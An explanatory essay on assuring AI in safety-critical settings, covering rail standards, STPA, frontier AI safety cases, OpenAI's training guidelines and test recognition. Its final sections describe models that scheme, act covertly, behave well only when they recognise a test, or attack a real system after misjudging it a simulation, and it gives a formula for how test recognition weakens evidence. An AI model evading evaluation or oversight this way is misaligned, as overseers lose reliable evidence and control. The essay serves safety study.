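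ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification, is useful for safeguards. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it emphasises whether people can observe an AI system, take back control and verify that the transfer works. Engineers can test the transfer on a learned controller by unplugging it. With an agent, they would also have to check that it has no other means of access, such as an account it created earlier.

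### Rail as a check

Railways use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, for example to predict faults in track equipment, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, engineers at the train maker Alstom. Yet a train usually has a good safe state, because it can stop. This suggests that the lack of a safe state isn't the main obstacle to using AI in safety functions.

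Automation alone doesn't make existing standards fail. Copenhagen's driverless metro uses conventional control. Its speed control and its interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 4, and its door control must meet SIL 3.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these levels with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is real, but the two figures have different units, since accuracy counts errors per case and a SIL counts dangerous failures per hour. If a line has one obstacle on the track every 10,000 hours and the AI misses 1% of them, it fails dangerously

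0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶ times an hour,

which is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. For SIL 4 it would have to miss fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000, and its developers would still have to satisfy the standard's requirements for how they built it.

One technique the Alstom engineers recommend is to limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the network classifies a signal as red, with a score 3 higher than that of the next-best answer, and this lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the image. Then no change smaller than 1.5 units can alter the answer. If this margin is too small, the system can use a slower method or ask a person. The guarantee covers only images close to the one the camera took, and the original answer could still be wrong.

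Rail has the same problem with updates as aviation, even though a train has a much better safe state than an aircraft. Engineers can detect when the data have drifted from the training conditions, but retraining may mean revising the documented operating domain, which is slow and expensive.

### Looking for unsafe commands

STPA, the hazard analysis method that government advice recommends for AI agents, can reveal commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method's four steps, taken from its handbook. Engineers define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback they get), identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could cause them.

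For the agent that could burst a water main with one permitted command, the third step might produce this:

| Type of unsafe action | Example with "close valve" | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The main leaks and the valve stays open | A separate flow alarm alerts an operator |
| Giving it when it causes harm | The valve shuts within six seconds and the surge bursts the main | The motor takes several minutes to close the valve |
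| Wrong time or order | The valve closes before the hospital's other supply opens | An interlock enforces the order |
| Stopping too soon | The valve stops halfway and the leak continues | A position sensor reports an incomplete movement |

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons the agent might do this. Even if no part is broken, it might have an old pressure reading or mistake the real valve for a simulated one.

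In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an existing sketch of a safety case in which a developer uses monitoring and other controls to contain a possibly hostile model. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and found that STPA could identify causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. The result is encouraging but comes from one hypothetical scenario. He recommends using STPA to complement tests of a model's capabilities or to check their coverage.

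*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers do safety analysis. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls, rules that change between runs, and reports issued with unresolved errors. Most of these are ordinary failures of record-keeping and change control. A hazard study limited to the pump or aircraft under analysis would probably miss them.

STPA produces requirements but no failure rates. It also depends on a complete list of commands, which engineers can write for a controller with 26 possible messages but not for an agent that can type anything into a command line. For an agent, they have to do the analysis at the point where the equipment accepts commands.

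### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, proposed four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent the model from causing one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, set out how developers could use such cases in their decisions.

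The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research agenda that year. Its researchers have since published templates and sketches, including an argument that a model lacks the capability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and the control case that Mylius analysed. These are outlines, and a developer would have to supply the evidence.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They object mainly that it mostly tries to justify a finished model shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because nothing went wrong in tests. They also found a template that cites evidence directly for the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument for how the evidence supports the claim.

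Another problem is deciding what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold. That threshold is too high for a water company, because it could exclude a week without water in one town.

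The paper's example starts from the claim that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then considers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. The example groups the controls for each hazard by development, deployment and the period afterwards. For weapons, the developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse, adds further safeguards, and records who accepted the remaining risk. The evidence comes from published research, so the example demonstrates a better layout but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

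### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes moving part of the safety case earlier. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

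The dissent report is the kind of challenge that defenders of safety cases have long asked for. The automatic pause would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack, when staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a British nuclear operator has to convince an outside inspector. Auditors would have enough access to check the safety case, though Wallstreetcn does not mention any power to stop a run.

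The guidelines also exclude deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. None of this would assess what an agent could do at a particular water company, which would still need its own safety case.

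A later OpenAI proposal suggests that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. OpenAI has published measurements of its own models to help define the thresholds, but outsiders can't verify those measurements.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's warnings

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making safety cases stricter by requiring each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. "The agent passed 4,600 tests, so it will rarely fail" is not deductive. Engineers would have to add that the tests resemble real work, that nothing important has changed since, and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, which makes gaps in the argument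 easier to see.

Their later papers apply this experience to AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, written for a 2024 AISI conference, they worried that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify their methods. They also noted that critical systems need far more confidence than everyday software, and everyday methods don't scale up to provide it. In another 2024 paper, they considered it infeasible to understand AI as fully as engineers normally understand a critical component. They therefore preferred to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, although some guards need AI themselves, such as those that must recognise other vehicles.

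OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineering already accepts qualitative arguments, and that formal proofs will probably be difficult for such complex models. This is a reasonable defence of using safety cases at all, but it doesn't provide the extra confidence that a critical system needs.

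The warning about boundaries is harder to answer. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that too small a boundary leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while too large a one includes things the designer can't control. For instance, a boundary around OpenAI's sandbox would have left out the package service through which agents reached the internet. Long, a doctoral student at York, argues that applying safety engineering to highly capable AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems.

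*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, and could approve dangerous models. Westover is objecting to the use of safety cases to decide how fast the whole industry should advance. His objection has less force for an agent that only drafts work orders, because that safety case can rest on what the plant prevents the agent from doing. It gets stronger as the agent is given more authority, because the safety case then depends more on how the agent behaves.

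### The conditions that operators face

Evidence about an AI system can also come from the wrong conditions. In an August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, examined this problem by comparing what researchers assume with the constraints operators face. They screened 250 records, kept 226, and coded them against 50 questions about five kinds of risk, then merged the questions into 21 categories.

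Researchers typically assume repeatable offline experiments, available data and clear system boundaries. Operators have plants that run continuously, few opportunities for testing, missing measurements, and suppliers who won't show them the model. The review turns these constraints into five assurance criteria:

| Criterion | What research usually covers | What an operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | How accurately or quickly software detects a problem | The total time until the plant is safe, including human decisions |
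| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced an output | Whether to trust it, override it or use the fallback |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to one type of attack | Safety when several attacks and faults coincide |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Where a component came from and whether anyone altered it | Which systems contain a suspect component, and how to replace it quickly |
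| Incident response | Technical failures of the model | How to isolate the AI, preserve evidence and keep the service running |

The first criterion is probably the easiest to apply. For example, under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, up to an hour can pass before containment begins, however accurate the detector is.

The criteria don't include pass marks, and Thapa and colleagues do not present them as a complete compliance framework. The evidence behind them is uneven, with 157 of the included sources concerning new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 concerning failures that spread between systems. These counts reflect what people have published, not how often incidents happen. The coding required judgement, and the review's fixed categories may have favoured findings that fit them.

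### Gaps that existing methods could close

Many of the failed assumptions in the table can be fixed without a scientific discovery. An operator can record the agent's model version, instructions, documents and permissions, and repeat its tests when any of them changes. Contracts or laws can give inspectors access. Operators can pool data on trips, overrides and near misses, and time a full drill from the first alarm to the safe state. Rail companies could agree on a standard way to describe operating domains, which would make retraining cheaper to approve.

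Better standards would also help, and drafting them mostly takes time and agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Standards written by developers would still need outside review, especially from people who run plants.

Other gaps need new science. Nobody can yet specify everything an agent should do in an open-ended job, or show from its weights that it will do it. Engineers also cannot reliably predict when an AI monitor will make the same mistake as the AI it watches. The most serious gap for testing is that a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

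### When behaviour changes under test

Statistical testing assumes that a system treats a test like a real task. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in a fraction p of real tasks, but recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in tests is then

p × (1 − r).

Suppose an agent fails 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always passes those. It then fails only 1 test in 10,000 and has about a 63% chance of passing all of 4,600 tests, a result that would normally give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Engineers could compensate by running ten times as many tests if they knew that the agent recognised 90% of them, but they usually don't know the percentage. If the agent recognised every test, it would pass however many they ran.

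Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), written with AISI researchers among others, addressed the related problem of models that hide their capabilities and objectives. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that extra training had cut the rate of covert actions in their tests from over 10% to under 1% for some models. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they knew they were being evaluated, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system after deciding that it was in a simulation.

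Tests still catch many problems. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor, according to thezvi. But tests can miss problems even when no deception is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing evaluations had missed and that appeared when the company used a long-running model internally. The company then paused access and wrote new evaluations.

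OpenAI's September guidelines require developers to track whether models recognise tests and to block training above set thresholds. Developers can look for this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a simpler version of this problem. The company programmed them to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and investigators could then look for the code responsible. Measuring an AI's behaviour in ordinary use can likewise reveal frequent, minor misbehaviour, but it would detect a rare and disastrous action only after it had happened. An AI may also contain no such code, because a network can learn to recognise tests without anyone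 programming it to.

An operator can make tests harder to recognise by replaying recorded plant data, or by connecting the agent to live readings while blocking its commands. An agent whose commands are blocked may notice that they have no effect. Test recognition is mainly a problem with general-purpose agents, because a narrow learned controller that receives a dozen sensor readings has much less information for distinguishing a test from real operation.
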